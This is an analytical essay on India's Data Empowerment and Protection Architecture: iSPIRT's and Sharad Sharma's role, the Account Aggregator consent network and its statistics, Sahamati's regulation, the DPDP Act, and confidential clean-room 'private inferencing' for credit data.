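# Sharad Sharma and India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture

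## Sharad Sharma, iSPIRT and the argument for data empowerment

The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is a set of technical and legal rules for sharing personal data in India. The rules let a person tell one institution, such as a bank, to send some of their records to another, such as a lender. An intermediary carries the permission between the two. Finance was the first sector to use the rules, starting in September 2021. The rules' designers belong to iSPIRT, the Indian Software Product Industry Roundtable, a non-profit think tank in Bengaluru whose members are mostly volunteers from the technology industry.

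Sharad Sharma co-founded iSPIRT and sits on its governing council. Before that, Sharma ran Yahoo's research and development arm in India and co-founded a wireless company that is now part of Cisco, according to the author note in *The design of a data governance system* by Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues (2022). iSPIRT formally launched in 2013, though its volunteers had been working since 2009. Its members explain their purpose through the story of "Rajni", which appears in ThePrint's *‘All about helping Rajni’*. Rajni is a village vegetable seller modelled on a woman they met on a field trip in 2014. She borrows from a moneylender each morning and repays with heavy interest each night. No bank lends to her because it might spend 1,500 rupees on the officer and paperwork for a 500-rupee loan.

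iSPIRT's answer was India Stack, a family of shared digital systems on which banks and companies can build services. Aadhaar, launched in 2010, lets people prove who they are. The Unified Payments Interface, launched in 2016, moves money between them cheaply. DEPA is the last layer, and its job in Rajni's case is to let a lender see evidence that she can repay.

### From photocopies to a consent file

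iSPIRT's *The best way forward for Privacy is to open up your data* traces the idea to the misuse of photocopies. People proved their identity with signed copies of their Aadhaar cards, usually with no purpose written on them, and thieves reused some of the copies. The identity authority responded with an electronic check that, with the holder's agreement, sent a signed, encrypted copy of their details directly to the company that needed them. The electronics ministry then extended the method to other documents through DigiLocker, an online store to which any institution can issue signed records. Both systems let people only agree or refuse. iSPIRT wanted them to be able to set terms, so it proposed a "consent artefact", a signed, machine-readable file that names the parties, the data and the period, and states whether the recipient may store the data or pass it on.

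Regulators were moving in the same direction. In December 2014 a joint group from India's four financial regulators recommended a service that would show a person all their accounts in one view. In January 2016 iSPIRT unveiled India Stack at a government event, and that September the Reserve Bank of India created a licence for Account Aggregators, the intermediaries that now handle users' consent to share financial data. iSPIRT dates the launch of DEPA under that name to an August 2017 seminar it held with the think tank Carnegie India. Sharma spoke on the panel. According to the summary in Carnegie India's *Who Owns Personal Data* (2017), some participants wanted user consent, DEPA's central idea, at the forefront of policy, while others thought a focus on consent "might be limiting" and preferred strong accountability for the institutions that hold data. The summary does not record which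 side Sharma took.

Three years later NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the fullest official statement, *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), as a draft for discussion.

### The case for a neutral carrier of consent

The draft begins with the problem of scattered records. A shopkeeper's history is spread across her bank, the tax system and perhaps an online marketplace, each with its own formats. To show it to a lender, she prints and notarises statements, or gives her password to a company that logs in as her and copies the pages. The institutions holding the records profit from them. The draft does not object to that profit in itself, but says "the problem is that individuals and small firms do not benefit". It puts the unmet credit needs of small businesses at 20 to 25 trillion rupees. The hope was that lenders who could see a firm's past turnover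 would lend against it without demanding collateral.

The DEPA paper argues that individuals should decide when their records are shared because they are the best judges of the right uses of their own data. It gives little evidence for this premise, and some of its own proposals fit poorly with it. The future tools it proposes include "speedbumps" before consent and cooling-off periods for sensitive data, which would be of little use to people who already judged well. A fair reading is that the premise concerns entitlement more than skill. A bank's interests differ from its customer's, so the choice should be the customer's even if she sometimes chooses badly.

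If neither the holder nor the would-be user of a person's data has her interests at heart, neither should manage her consent. DEPA therefore separates collecting consent from using data, and gives the first task to a new kind of firm, the consent manager. This firm shows her each request, records her answer and keeps the log, but may not read or store the data. NITI Aayog contrasted this with Open Banking in the UK, where the firm that gathers the consent also gathers the data. The drafters also expected specialist firms to compete to reach people who do not read legal forms, for instance through audio, video or a human agent. Because every consent manager would connect to the same network, a lender would not need a private agreement with each bank.

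The weak point is the payment model, in which the drafters expected consent managers to charge data users and waive fees for individuals. A firm that earns money when lenders request data has some reason to want more requests approved, even if it never sees the contents. Competition and the freedom to switch managers may restrain that incentive, but the separation alone does not make the intermediary neutral.

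The design requires consent to have six properties, which the drafters abbreviated as ORGANS. The shopkeeper's loan application can illustrate each of them:

- Open: all institutions follow one public standard, so her bank can answer a lender it has never dealt with.
- Revocable: having agreed to send monthly statements for a year, she can cancel the rest when she repays early.
- Granular: she shares six months of transactions from her business account, for this application, and leaves her savings account out.
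- Auditable: if she later disputes what she approved, signed logs show the request and her answer.
- Notice: she receives a text message or similar alert when someone requests her data, and again when her bank sends it or declines.
- Secure: encryption keeps the statements unreadable in transit, and a digital signature exposes any tampering.

### The 2022 paper

Sharma's most developed published argument is a May 2022 paper written with Siddharth Shetty of iSPIRT and with Siddharth Tiwari and Frank Packer of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The bank published it without endorsing its views. Tiwari and colleagues treat the problem of data silos as a market failure. Privacy laws in most countries already give people the right to withhold consent, but companies ask for consent at sign-up, in sweeping terms, when customers are impatient and may not know what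 their data are worth. The data are then stored in incompatible formats, so even customers who know their value can do little with them. They propose asking for narrower consent just before each transfer.

The extent of a person's claim over data depends on the kind of data. Passwords and biometrics should never be shared. Profile data, such as an address, and generated data, such as a payment history, should be shared only with consent. Derived data are a harder case because a lender produces a credit score itself but could not do so without the records of many customers. The paper gives those customers "at least a partial claim" and proposes "some form of consent". Anonymised and public data fall outside the scheme.

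The paper contrasts this with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It calls the EU the global leader in data regulation and credits the GDPR with sound principles, including purpose limitation and data minimisation, but criticises its enforcement. On the paper's reading, the GDPR makes consent the primary ground for processing but provides no good way to enforce notice, narrow requests or common formats, so technology companies can carry on much as before once a user has clicked "agree". The paper adds that compliance costs may have favoured large firms over small entrants, and takes the EU's plans for further data-sharing laws as a sign that the GDPR was not enough.

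Part of this is overstated. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful grounds for processing, including contract and legitimate interests, and does not rank consent above the rest. The comparison also sets a general law, which binds every organisation that handles personal data, against a transfer system for one industry. The narrower point, that a legal right to move one's data is of little use without shared formats and a working channel, seems right, and DEPA adds something there. NITI Aayog had contrasted the aims, saying that Europe legislates to prevent harm while India also wants people to gain from their data. iSPIRT volunteers had pressed the same view during the debate on India's privacy bill. iSPIRT's *How To Empower 1.3 Billion Citizens With Their Data* asked for a law that would help users "generate wealth" from their data as well as limit its exploitation.

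Tiwari and colleagues then score DEPA against a template of eleven attributes, each judged once for policy and once for technology. DEPA meets all of them except interoperability, which it meets in part because the system covered only finance. This result deserves little weight because the ORGANS principles in the template come from the 2020 draft, which iSPIRT prepared, so the test largely compares DEPA with its own principles. Their claim that the system can work at scale with low transaction costs was also premature. One supplier's charge of 5 rupees (about 7 US cents) per transfer was low, but the network had handled only 230,000 consent requests in its first 30 weeks, when the participating banks held 215 million accounts.

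The paper acknowledges that digital data can be copied after a transfer, and that nothing in the architecture stopped a lender from keeping the statements too long or using them for another purpose. To close this gap, it looked to confidential clean rooms, isolated computing environments from which only results can leave. NITI Aayog's drafters had already conceded something similar in 2020. The consent artefact had room for several kinds of permission, including one that would let a lender check whether a borrower's income was above a certain level without receiving a copy of the data, but only permission to store had a clear technical specification.

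Writing alone, Sharma makes a less philosophical case in *A New Chapter for Sahamati*, a 2022 post on iSPIRT's blog that hardly mentions autonomy. The post describes DEPA as technology that helps companies innovate faster and regulators regulate better, and the benefit Sharma looks forward to is lending to small businesses against their cash flow. This case is compatible with the argument from individual control but does not depend on it. DEPA could succeed on Sharma's terms, by increasing credit and improving regulation, even if borrowers felt no more in charge of their data than before.

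### Sharing, collection and the power to refuse

The volunteers who introduced DEPA wrote that it offered "a right to consented sharing, and not consented collection". They called the question of what a company may collect in the first place a "tricky issue" that needed law before anyone could build tools for it. The 2022 paper is less precise. Its abstract says DEPA will restore control by requiring consent before "collection, sharing and processing", and its first example of market failure, the sweeping form at sign-up, is a failure of collection. DEPA does not change that form. A shopping platform that records everything a customer looks at can go on doing so. If the platform ever joins the network, the customer will be able to send a copy of the record elsewhere.

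That helps someone who needs to prove her turnover, but it does much less about the power of companies that hold a great deal of data. Tanay Mahindru and Anushka Mittal, writing for the Indian research group IT for Change, observed in *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture* (2021) that the most valuable material for targeting advertisements and training algorithms is often behavioural and non-personal data, which DEPA does not cover. Complaints about companies' power continue. *The consent trap* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week about digital platforms, described consent in India as something that "often resembles coerced participation", because users must accept the terms in full or lose the service.

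On whether a loan applicant can refuse to share data, NITI Aayog's draft pointed to the privacy bill then before Parliament, which would have barred companies from making a service conditional on consent. Parliament never enacted that bill, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act followed only in 2023. Such a rule also fits lending poorly, because a lender with no collateral and no evidence of income has good reason to turn an applicant down. An applicant who has no other proof and refuses to share data therefore goes without the loan. DEPA can protect only smaller choices: which account to share, how many months of records to include, and whether to use a digital channel at all.

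Mahindru and Mittal feared that lenders would ask for more data than they need and turn away anyone who declined, as many phone apps do with permissions. They also expected the voluntary channel to become compulsory in practice, and cited FASTag, India's electronic road toll, which began as an optional experiment in 2014 and was mandatory by 2021, with double tolls for drivers who entered its lanes without a tag. They worried that lenders would come to treat a missing digital record as a sign of bad credit, which would hurt women and rural borrowers most. They made these forecasts when the financial network was about three months old. The main defence against excessive requests is minimal request templates, which the 2020 drafters proposed and the 2022 paper describes as part of the system, but the templates work only if someone rejects the excessive requests.

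The two sides are closer than they sound on whether consent is enough. The 2020 paper "Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture" said that consent "cannot be the only backstop" and called for a data protection authority, penalties and sector guidelines alongside it. iSPIRT has since gone further, acknowledging "many business scenarios where consent alone is not sufficient". The practical difficulty was that the consent system went live about two years before the general law that was supposed to support it.

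### Who should design public infrastructure

In the acknowledgements to the 2020 draft, NITI Aayog's senior adviser Anna Roy thanked iSPIRT's team for "their initiative and effort in preparing this paper". A government body had thus published, as its own proposal, a document written largely by the private group whose design it recommended. The draft also assigned Sahamati, an industry alliance that iSPIRT was then incubating, to write guidelines and monitor compliance in finance. Sharma had also served on the Reserve Bank's committee on small-business credit, whose 2019 report recommended Account Aggregators.

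Mahindru and Mittal saw this as part of a wider pattern in which a few informally chosen organisations shape public policy without public accountability. They noted that iSPIRT was describing DEPA more than a year before any government publication mentioned it. The Quint's *NITI Aayog’s New ‘India Model’ For Personal Data Sharing Explained* objected that the public had no part in shaping the policy before the draft appeared. A consultation then ran until the end of November 2020, but by the time it opened, the Reserve Bank had published the technical specifications and approved seven Account Aggregators in principle, so commenters were responding to a system already being built. Writing in 2024 for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI), the lawyer Smriti Parsheera criticised India's digital infrastructure more broadly, objecting to its lack of safeguards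 on competition, governance and accountability rather than to private ownership itself.

iSPIRT's reply deals mainly with money. According to iSPIRT, it has no commercial arrangements with the government or with companies, advises officials only on technology, and never recommends vendors or licence applicants; the Reserve Bank alone chooses the Account Aggregators. Volunteers declare their conflicts of interest, and those who leave policy work for industry must wait out a cooling-off period. Sharma told ThePrint that iSPIRT refuses government funding because it wants to be the government's partner, and that volunteers who lobby officials may not invest in start-ups that stand to benefit. That rule matters in Sharma's own case, since the author note in Tiwari and colleagues lists over two dozen technology investments. iSPIRT does accept donations from some of the companies it works with,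 and says it spreads them so that it depends on no single source.

iSPIRT's internal rules have failed at least once. In 2017 Sharma admitted to using anonymous Twitter accounts to troll critics of Aadhaar, and apologised. An internal committee restricted Sharma's dealings with the public, but several members left because they considered this too lenient, according to Business Standard's *iSPIRT sees dissent rising after Sharad Sharma's lax treatment*.

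Rules on conflicts of interest also answer only part of the objection, because a volunteer with nothing to gain can still make choices for a billion people who had no say in them. Sharma responds in the 2022 post that volunteers are the right owners of such technology. He argues that yoga belongs to yogis and ashrams, not to a ministry or to companies, and that other countries avoided India's electronic voting machines because the Indian government controls them. This has some force as an argument for exporting DEPA, but it gives Indians no way to contest the design. The regulators' role since 2014 is a better defence, because the Reserve Bank can refuse, amend or withdraw what iSPIRT proposes. Tiwari and colleagues describe an oversight structure like this, in which the Reserve Bank is the regulator, its technology subsidiary is in charge of standards and Sahamati coordinates the industry.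 iSPIRT has no formal place in it, yet Sharma wrote in the same year that iSPIRT "recognizes its responsibility to keep evolving DEPA".

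## The Account Aggregator network and Sahamati

Account Aggregators, DEPA's consent managers for finance, carry the customer's permission and records between a data provider, such as a bank, and a data user, such as a lender. They may not run any other business. Only firms overseen by a financial regulator can be data users, so Rajni's moneylender could not request her records this way even if she agreed.

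### One loan application

Suppose a hardware trader asks a finance company for a one-year loan to buy stock, and the company wants to see the account into which her customers pay. She signs up with an aggregator, which gives her an identifier, and links her bank account to it. The aggregator may not ask for her banking password under the current directions, which the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued to replace its earlier rules. Sahamati's *Consent Workflow* and the directions describe what happens next:

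1. The finance company sends the aggregator a request stating which data it wants, why and for how long.
2. The aggregator shows the request in its app. The trader chooses which linked accounts to include, then approves or refuses. The finance company takes no part in this step and cannot see her accounts.
3. If she approves, the aggregator signs a consent artefact and sends it to the finance company and the bank.
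4. The finance company asks for the records, quoting the artefact. The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and use match, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then signs the statements, encrypts them and returns them in real time.
5. The aggregator passes the encrypted file to the finance company, which unlocks it.

The aggregator cannot read the file because it never has the encryption key. For each request, the finance company creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and sends the other with the request. The bank does the same. Each side combines its own secret key with the other's public key to produce the same encryption key. The aggregator relays only the public keys, which are not enough to work out the encryption key. It can still tell from its log that the trader was looking for credit, which company she approached and where she banks.

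*RBI AA Swagger*, by the developer itsbalamurali (2019), reproduces the technical specification from ReBIT, the Reserve Bank's technology subsidiary. It gives the main fields of a consent request, which the artefact then records. The values below, for the trader's loan, are hypothetical.

| Field | What it settles | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Who is consenting | trader@aggregator |
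| Data consumer | Who receives the records | The finance company's network ID |
| Purpose | Why it wants them | Assess and monitor a business loan |
| Financial information type | Which kind of account | Deposit |
| Consent type | Profile, balance or transactions | Balance and transactions |
| Start and expiry | When the company may fetch data | 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027 |
| Data range | Which period the records cover | 1 June 2026 to 30 November 2027 |
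| Fetch type | Once or repeatedly | Periodic |
| Frequency | How often | Once a month |
| Consent mode | View, store, query or stream | Store |
| Data life | How long the company may keep the data | Three months |
| Data filter | Which transactions the bank sends | 1,000 rupees or more |

The Reserve Bank also requires the artefact to include the aggregator's signature and an address for notices sent each time someone uses the artefact. Unacores' *API Version Update*, a service provider's guide to the later version 2.0.1, lists the same four modes and the same choice between one-time and periodic access.

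The finance company fills in most of these fields. iSPIRT complained that people could only agree or refuse under the earlier identity and document systems, and the trader can do little more here. She can leave out an account, but the documented flow has no step for offering three months of statements instead of six, or for asking for a shorter data life. The data life field accepts a value meaning "no limit", so the format allows a lender to ask to keep her records indefinitely.

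If the trader repays early, she can revoke the consent in full or in part. The aggregator sends the bank a new artefact, and the monthly transfers stop. The finance company keeps the statements it already has. It may use them only as the artefact allows, so the three-month limit still applies. But the directions contain no rule on deleting data after revocation and give the aggregator no way to check what the company does with the data.

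### From licence to network

The network launched publicly on 2 September 2021, five years after the Reserve Bank issued its directions in September 2016. The technical work accounts for some of the delay. In September 2019, ReBIT's specification still listed the aggregators' technical standards as "coming soon". Growth was slow at first. Panda reported in *All 12 public sector banks go live on account aggregator network* in August 2022 that customers had linked only about 0.97 million accounts, although the banks then on the network held over a billion.

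The Reserve Bank has since used its authority to push institutions to join the network. A firm under its supervision that joins to receive data must also join to provide it, if it holds records of the kinds the directions cover. A bank therefore cannot collect account statements from its rivals while withholding its own. The records covered now include deposits, shares, insurance policies and two of the returns that businesses file for goods and services tax. Those returns could give the trader's lender a second source of information about her sales.

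The single network that the 2020 draft promised took much longer. Lenders had to sign up with each aggregator separately and often worked with only a few, according to Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026). If the trader's bank had no connection to her lender's aggregator, her application stalled.

In October 2026 the Reserve Bank announced that aggregators would have to interoperate, so that a customer of one could have records fetched through any of them. It set a deadline of 31 December and then moved it to 1 December. Nikhil Kurhe, who runs the technology firm Finarkein, called the first release a "version zero" and expected some of the larger banks to need more time.

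### Sahamati

Sahamati, the alliance that iSPIRT incubated, coordinates the Account Aggregator network. Its name is Hindi for "consent". It describes itself as member-driven, and its committees include people from the aggregators and from the institutions that send and receive data. It publishes the network's statistics, warns aggregators when a bank's systems are performing badly, and promotes "Fair Use" standards for data requests. In 2026 it released a draft framework for AI agents that act on people's financial data.

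On 5 June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India accepted Sahamati's application to be the network's self-regulatory organisation (*Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for the Account Aggregator Ecosystem*, 2026). Sahamati now has official recognition for the work NITI Aayog's drafters wanted it to do, which was to write guidelines and monitor compliance. The Reserve Bank keeps the most important powers, since only it can inspect an aggregator or cancel its licence.

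Sahamati's income gives some cause for concern. Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026) describes a new price list under which data users pay a fee for each successful fetch, split between the aggregator, the data provider and Sahamati. For the first time, banks earn money for sharing data, but only if they meet minimum service levels, which should make the network more reliable. Customers pay nothing directly, but Sahamati, which is supposed to discourage excessive fetching, will now earn more when lenders fetch more. The committee that designed the model included data users, data providers and aggregators, but Business Standard mentions no customer representatives.

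Early in 2026 Sahamati credited its Fair Use standards with a 22.5% fall in monthly data fetches. That matches the drop from 371 million in December 2025 to 287 million in January on its *Ecosystem Dashboard*. One month's fall could have many causes, and by August the figure had risen back to 352 million. But new consents also grew over that period, and fetches per new consent fell from about 18 in December to 13 in August, so the standards may have had some lasting effect.

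### What the figures count

By August 2026 customers had linked 338 million accounts, up 24% since February, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits*. Business Standard reported on 1 December that the network had handled a cumulative 620 million consents and more than 7 billion data shares. At the end of October the network had 1,212 data users, 177 data providers and 16 aggregators.

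| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Enabled accounts | 2.88 billion (March 2026) | Accounts at connected institutions, whether or not the holder has ever used an aggregator |
| Linked accounts | 338 million (August 2026) | Accounts that customers have attached to an aggregator |
| Fulfilled consents | 620 million (December 2026) | Requests that led to at least one delivery of data |
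| Data shares | Over 7 billion (December 2026) | Successful fetches from linked accounts |
| Loans | 36.8 million (year to March 2026) | Sahamati's estimate of loans that the network facilitated |

People often confuse the first two rows, or mistake the number of accounts for the number of people. *Account Aggregator Framework*, from the finance ministry's Department of Financial Services, reported in September 2025 that 223 million "users" had linked their accounts, but that figure was the number of accounts, so a trader who links three is counted three times. A research centre at IIM Bangalore wrote of more than two billion linked accounts, which looks like the total for enabled accounts.

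The number of consents is a poor measure of customers' control over their data, though it is the figure most likely to be mistaken for one. It records that data moved after a customer pressed "approve", but not whether she understood the request, could have had the loan without approving it, or later tried to revoke her consent. There are more than 11 fetches for every consent, so most transfers involve no new decision by the customer.

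Sahamati's newsletter, *Varta* (2026), reported in July that data users had raised 1,972 million consent requests, of which 493 million, or a quarter, had led to data being delivered. In the other cases, some customers presumably refused, while others gave up halfway or met a bank whose systems were down. A count of refusals would be more informative, because the published totals do not separate these cases and could reflect either people exercising control or software that does not work.

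### Loans and borrowers

Credit for small firms was the benefit that Sharma and NITI Aayog's drafters most looked forward to. Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Powers ₹3.82 Lakh Crore in Credit* (2026) estimates that the network facilitated loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees in the year to March 2026. That would be 8.4% of India's lending to individuals and small businesses by value, and 11.8% by number of loans. The average loan comes to about 104,000 rupees. Banks made nearly half of this lending by value in the second half of the year, so the network is no longer mainly a tool for finance companies and start-ups.

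These numbers need more caution than the counts of consents and fetches, which come from the network's own traffic. Sahamati's *AA Ecosystem Overview* (2025) shows that the previous year's loan figures came from a survey in which leading institutions reported their own results. Those institutions accounted for roughly 50% to 65% of successful consents in their segments.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined H1 FY26* (2026) put all lending from the 2021 launch to September 2025 at 2.44 trillion rupees. The survey had assigned 1.08 trillion of that to the year ending in March 2025, so at most 1.36 trillion can belong to April through September 2025. That leaves at least 2.46 trillion for the next six months, more than in the network's first four years combined. Lending may have jumped that much, but a change of method seems more likely. The press release does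 not mention one.

Even a perfect count would not show that the network caused the lending, because the trader's finance company might have lent to her anyway based on a PDF statement. Sahamati reports that people new to formal credit took 18.2% of the loans at participating institutions, and women 19.8%. It gives no matching shares for loans made without aggregator data, so these figures don't show whether the network widened access. The release doesn't cover defaults either. A better test would supply shared records for only some of a set of similar applicants to the same lender, then compare approvals and repayments in the two groups.

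In *Ownership and Flow Primitives for Scalable Consent Management in Digital Public Infrastructures* (2025), Vaidyanathan, Srinivasa and two colleagues at IIIT Bangalore warn that if consent requests come too often, people may stop thinking about the implications of their answers. They support this with an argument but no measurements. They consider case-by-case approval suitable where requests are infrequent.

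Finance probably still meets that condition for most people. In August 2026 the network had 338 million linked accounts and fulfilled 28 million new consents, or one for every 12 accounts. Assuming four requests for each fulfilled consent, that is about one request a month for every three accounts. Frequent borrowers will see many more. For the trader, the pressure of needing the loan is likely to matter more than the number of screens.

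### Consent managers outside finance

Health care uses the same division of roles. Under the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, the government's digital health programme, a hospital or laboratory holds the record, a doctor elsewhere requests it, and a consent manager passes on the patient's decision. The National Health Authority, which runs the programme, also operates a consent manager, so patients rely on a government agency, while borrowers rely on licensed companies. Biometric Update's *India’s digital health ID system surpasses 900 million accounts* reports the number of health IDs. Like the count of enabled bank accounts, that figure does not measure how many people have shared a record.

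The DPDP Act of 2023 made the consent manager a legal role for all personal data. The person the data describe, whom the Act calls the data principal, may use a consent manager to give, review or withdraw consent. This covers a company's own collection of data as well as transfers between institutions, so it is broader than DEPA's original "consented sharing". However, neither the Act nor its 2025 Rules require companies to join a consent manager's platform, so a shopping site can keep using its own consent form.

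A consent manager must register with the Data Protection Board, the regulator the Act creates, and must act on the data principal's behalf. The Rules require it to be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, the same minimum the Reserve Bank sets for an aggregator. It must keep consent records for seven years, may not subcontract its duties, and must pass on data in a form it cannot read. Registration was due to open on 13 November 2026.

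The main duties on companies that process data take effect later, in May 2027. One would fill a gap in the trader's case by requiring the company to erase her data when she withdraws consent, unless another law requires the company to keep it. Lenders must keep many records by law, so this exception may be large.

Sahamati has welcomed the Act and hopes consent managers will serve many sectors. Two rules make it harder for Account Aggregators to take on the new role, though they seem natural candidates for it. The Reserve Bank forbids aggregators to do any other business, so one that wanted to handle consent for hospitals or shops would need an exemption or a separate company. The DPDP Rules also require a consent manager to avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use the data, including conflicts through its directors and senior managers. The Reserve Bank's directions require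 an aggregator's promoters and directors to be "fit and proper" but contain no such test of independence. One licensed aggregator, PB Financial, belongs to the group that owns Paisabazaar, an online marketplace for loans. An aggregator with ties like that can carry the trader's consent to a lender today, but it might not qualify as a consent manager under the Act.

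## Private inferencing: enforcing consent while data is in use

The trader's finance company is allowed to keep her statements for three months and use them only for her loan, but she cannot check that it obeys those terms. iSPIRT's unsigned blog post *DEPA Private Inferencing* starts from this weakness. It gives the example of a person who shares bank transactions with several lenders so that they can assess her for credit. Neither she nor her bank can see whether a lender is computing only a credit score or also working out what else to sell her. They also cannot tell whether it keeps the records too long or merges them with other data. iSPIRT concedes that today there are "no technical means to ensure that consent is respected".

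The Reserve Bank can inspect a lender and punish it, but misuse of this kind leaves few traces outside the lender's own computers. iSPIRT proposes letting the lender's software work on the records without the lender ever receiving them. "Inference" here means running a finished AI model on a new case, such as one loan applicant, to get a result. Tiwari and colleagues had already pointed to the proposed method, confidential clean rooms, in May 2022, and that November Microsoft (2022) presented it as the "next evolution of DEPA", with loan processing as an example.

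iSPIRT reserves "private inferencing" for computation inside a clean room. The term is easy to confuse with "DEPA Inference", which Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) uses for the Account Aggregator system, where the lender does receive the records.

### Using records without receiving them

A confidential clean room is a sealed area within a computer. Some processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and some graphics chips from NVIDIA, can isolate a program and its memory from everything else on the machine. The computer's owner and the cloud company that runs it should then be unable to read or alter what happens inside, so the lender can host the clean room itself. Applied to the trader's loan, the process would run roughly as follows:

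1. The finance company loads its credit model into the clean room, with any data of its own that the model needs.
2. The trader's bank gets a public key from a separate key service and encrypts her statements with it. Only the matching private key, which the key service holds, can unlock them.
3. The bank sends the encrypted statements to the clean room.
4. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the clean room and signs it with a key that the chip's maker can vouch for. This step is attestation. Changing a single line of the code would change the fingerprint.
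5. The key service checks that the hardware is genuine and that the fingerprint belongs to approved code. It then releases the private key in a wrapped form that only this clean room can open.
6. The model processes the statements and retains nothing afterwards.
7. A result in a preset format, such as a score or a yes or no, leaves the clean room.

As a further precaution in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the checker first sends a fresh random number, which the signed report must include. Without this number, someone could alter the software and then reuse a report from before the change.

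The key service belongs to Samyog, a non-profit body created for this purpose. It runs in its own protected hardware, so even Samyog's administrators cannot read the private keys. The finance company holds encrypted statements it cannot unlock, and Samyog governs the keys but does not receive the statements. iSPIRT says no participant can access the data alone.

Even if the clean room is sealed against outsiders, the lender's own program could still send the data out. To prevent this, Microsoft's 2022 design confined the program to a sandbox and passed all incoming and outgoing data through a checkpoint, which compared it with a written policy. iSPIRT likewise relies on the clean room to restrict what the model can read, keep and send.

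If all this works, private inferencing would leave the finance company with no copy of the trader's statements to delete when she revokes her consent. That would close a gap in the Account Aggregator network, where the company still has the statements it fetched before she revoked it.

The last step fits her case badly, however, because in iSPIRT's version the result goes back to the data provider, which here is her bank. The finance company needs the score to decide on the loan, and the trader may not want her bank to learn how another lender rates her, since the bank might compete for her business. iSPIRT does not explain how its example of several lenders would work under this rule. The obvious change would be to send the score to the lender, but the lender's model could then leak her data through the score.

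### A bank, a fintech company and two million answers

The first deployment avoids this difficulty because the data provider itself wants the answer. A fintech company, which iSPIRT does not name, asks a large commercial bank whether one of the fintech company's customers already has an account there. The fintech company encrypts identifying details, such as the customer's mobile number and tax number, and sends them to a clean room that already contains the bank's customer list. Software looks for a match and returns yes or no. The bank does not learn whom the fintech company asked about.

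iSPIRT reports over 2 million of these checks in the first two weeks, 99% of them answered in under 100 milliseconds. The post has no date, but it was online by 13 May 2026, so the system was probably running by the end of April. iSPIRT has not announced a second deployment in its later posts, which include iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, written after the electronics ministry launched its AI training handbook on 30 October. Another of these posts describes putting the infrastructure into operation as the "critical imperative", which suggests that use is still limited.

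The figures do show that the method is feasible. Encryption and protected hardware did not make the check too slow for a customer waiting at a screen, and the bank was satisfied on security and compliance. But the load was light. Two million checks in two weeks averages about 1.7 a second, and the Account Aggregator network handled about 80 times as many fetches a day in August.

We can also learn little about complex models from the check, since looking up a number in a list needs no AI. *MazeNet*, a study of running neural networks on cloud computers, suggests how much protection might slow such models down. It compared image-recognition networks that ran entirely inside protected hardware with a split design that moved part of the work to faster, unprotected processors. The split design handled up to 30 times as many requests and cut the delay by up to a factor of five. Newer chips should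 narrow that gap. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI chips with built-in protection and ways to connect a protected processor to a chip that lacks it. Many credit-scoring models are also small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. A large language model reading a year of the trader's transactions would be a much harder test, and iSPIRT has published no results for one.

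Whether the clean room protects customers better depends on what would have happened without it. If the fintech company would otherwise have sent their phone and tax numbers to the bank in readable form, customers have clearly gained. But iSPIRT's account of why the bank wanted the system suggests another possibility. Once the DPDP Act's main duties apply, a bank that sees these details must manage the customer's consent and everything that later happens to the data. Banks often have dozens of such partners, which multiplies the work. Without the clean room, some of these checks might therefore never have taken place, in which case it has made a new disclosure worthwhile by reducing the work required.

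State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, has already bought software and hardware to comply with the Act and aims to be ready five months before the May 2027 deadline, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026). It is unclear how much of the compliance burden a clean room would remove, because the Act places its duties on whoever decides the purpose and means of processing, alone or with others. A bank that supplies the customer list and hosts the computation may fit that description even if it cannot read the data it receives.

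### Who approves the code

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is harmless, so someone has to read the code and decide. In NVIDIA's general scheme, the owner of the model sets the rules for releasing keys. iSPIRT gives that job to Samyog, which makes sense when the data belong to someone else, because a bank should not approve the software that limits what it can do with the data. But if Samyog's reviewers missed a flaw that let data out, the flawed program would pass every technical check and the key service would release keys to it.

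That gives Samyog considerable power. iSPIRT calls it a neutral self-regulatory organisation but does not say who runs it, who pays for it or how it reviews code. The Reserve Bank has had a framework for recognising self-regulatory bodies since March 2024. It recognised one for fintech companies that August, as Chambers' *Fintech 2026* reports, and Sahamati in June 2026. iSPIRT names no regulator that has recognised Samyog. Microsoft's earlier design included a regulator or auditor in the certification process, which would give the public someone to hold responsible.

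Controlling what data is used for is harder than preventing leaks. iSPIRT says that Samyog approves the clean room code, but it does not say that anyone examines the model a lender loads into the clean room. If the permitted output is a number from 0 to 100, it could be the chance that the trader will default or the chance that she will buy insurance if someone calls her. The second would help the lender cross-sell, which iSPIRT set out to prevent. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would have to study the model, which lenders regard as a trade secret and update often. Anthropic treats keeping the model secret as one of the two aims of confidential inference, along with keeping the data secret. An auditor bound to confidentiality could review the model without disclosing it, but the guarantee would then depend on the auditor's judgement as well as on cryptography.

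The protection also depends on the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware. The makers have fixed many of the flaws with updates, but they don't promise to prevent some attacks that require physical access to the machine. iSPIRT's design lets the data consumer host the clean room, so a bank that runs it in its own building has physical access to the hardware that is supposed to keep it out. Renting the machine from a cloud company would be safer in this respect, provided the two do not collude.

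iSPIRT points out that WhatsApp and Signal already use such hardware on a large scale, which is good evidence that it is practical. There are also ways to depend less on any one machine. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SPRINT*, use multi-party computation, which divides the data and the calculation among several service providers so that no single provider sees the whole. A breach at one of them would then reveal little. The method generally costs more time and network traffic, and it fails if enough of the providers pool what they hold.

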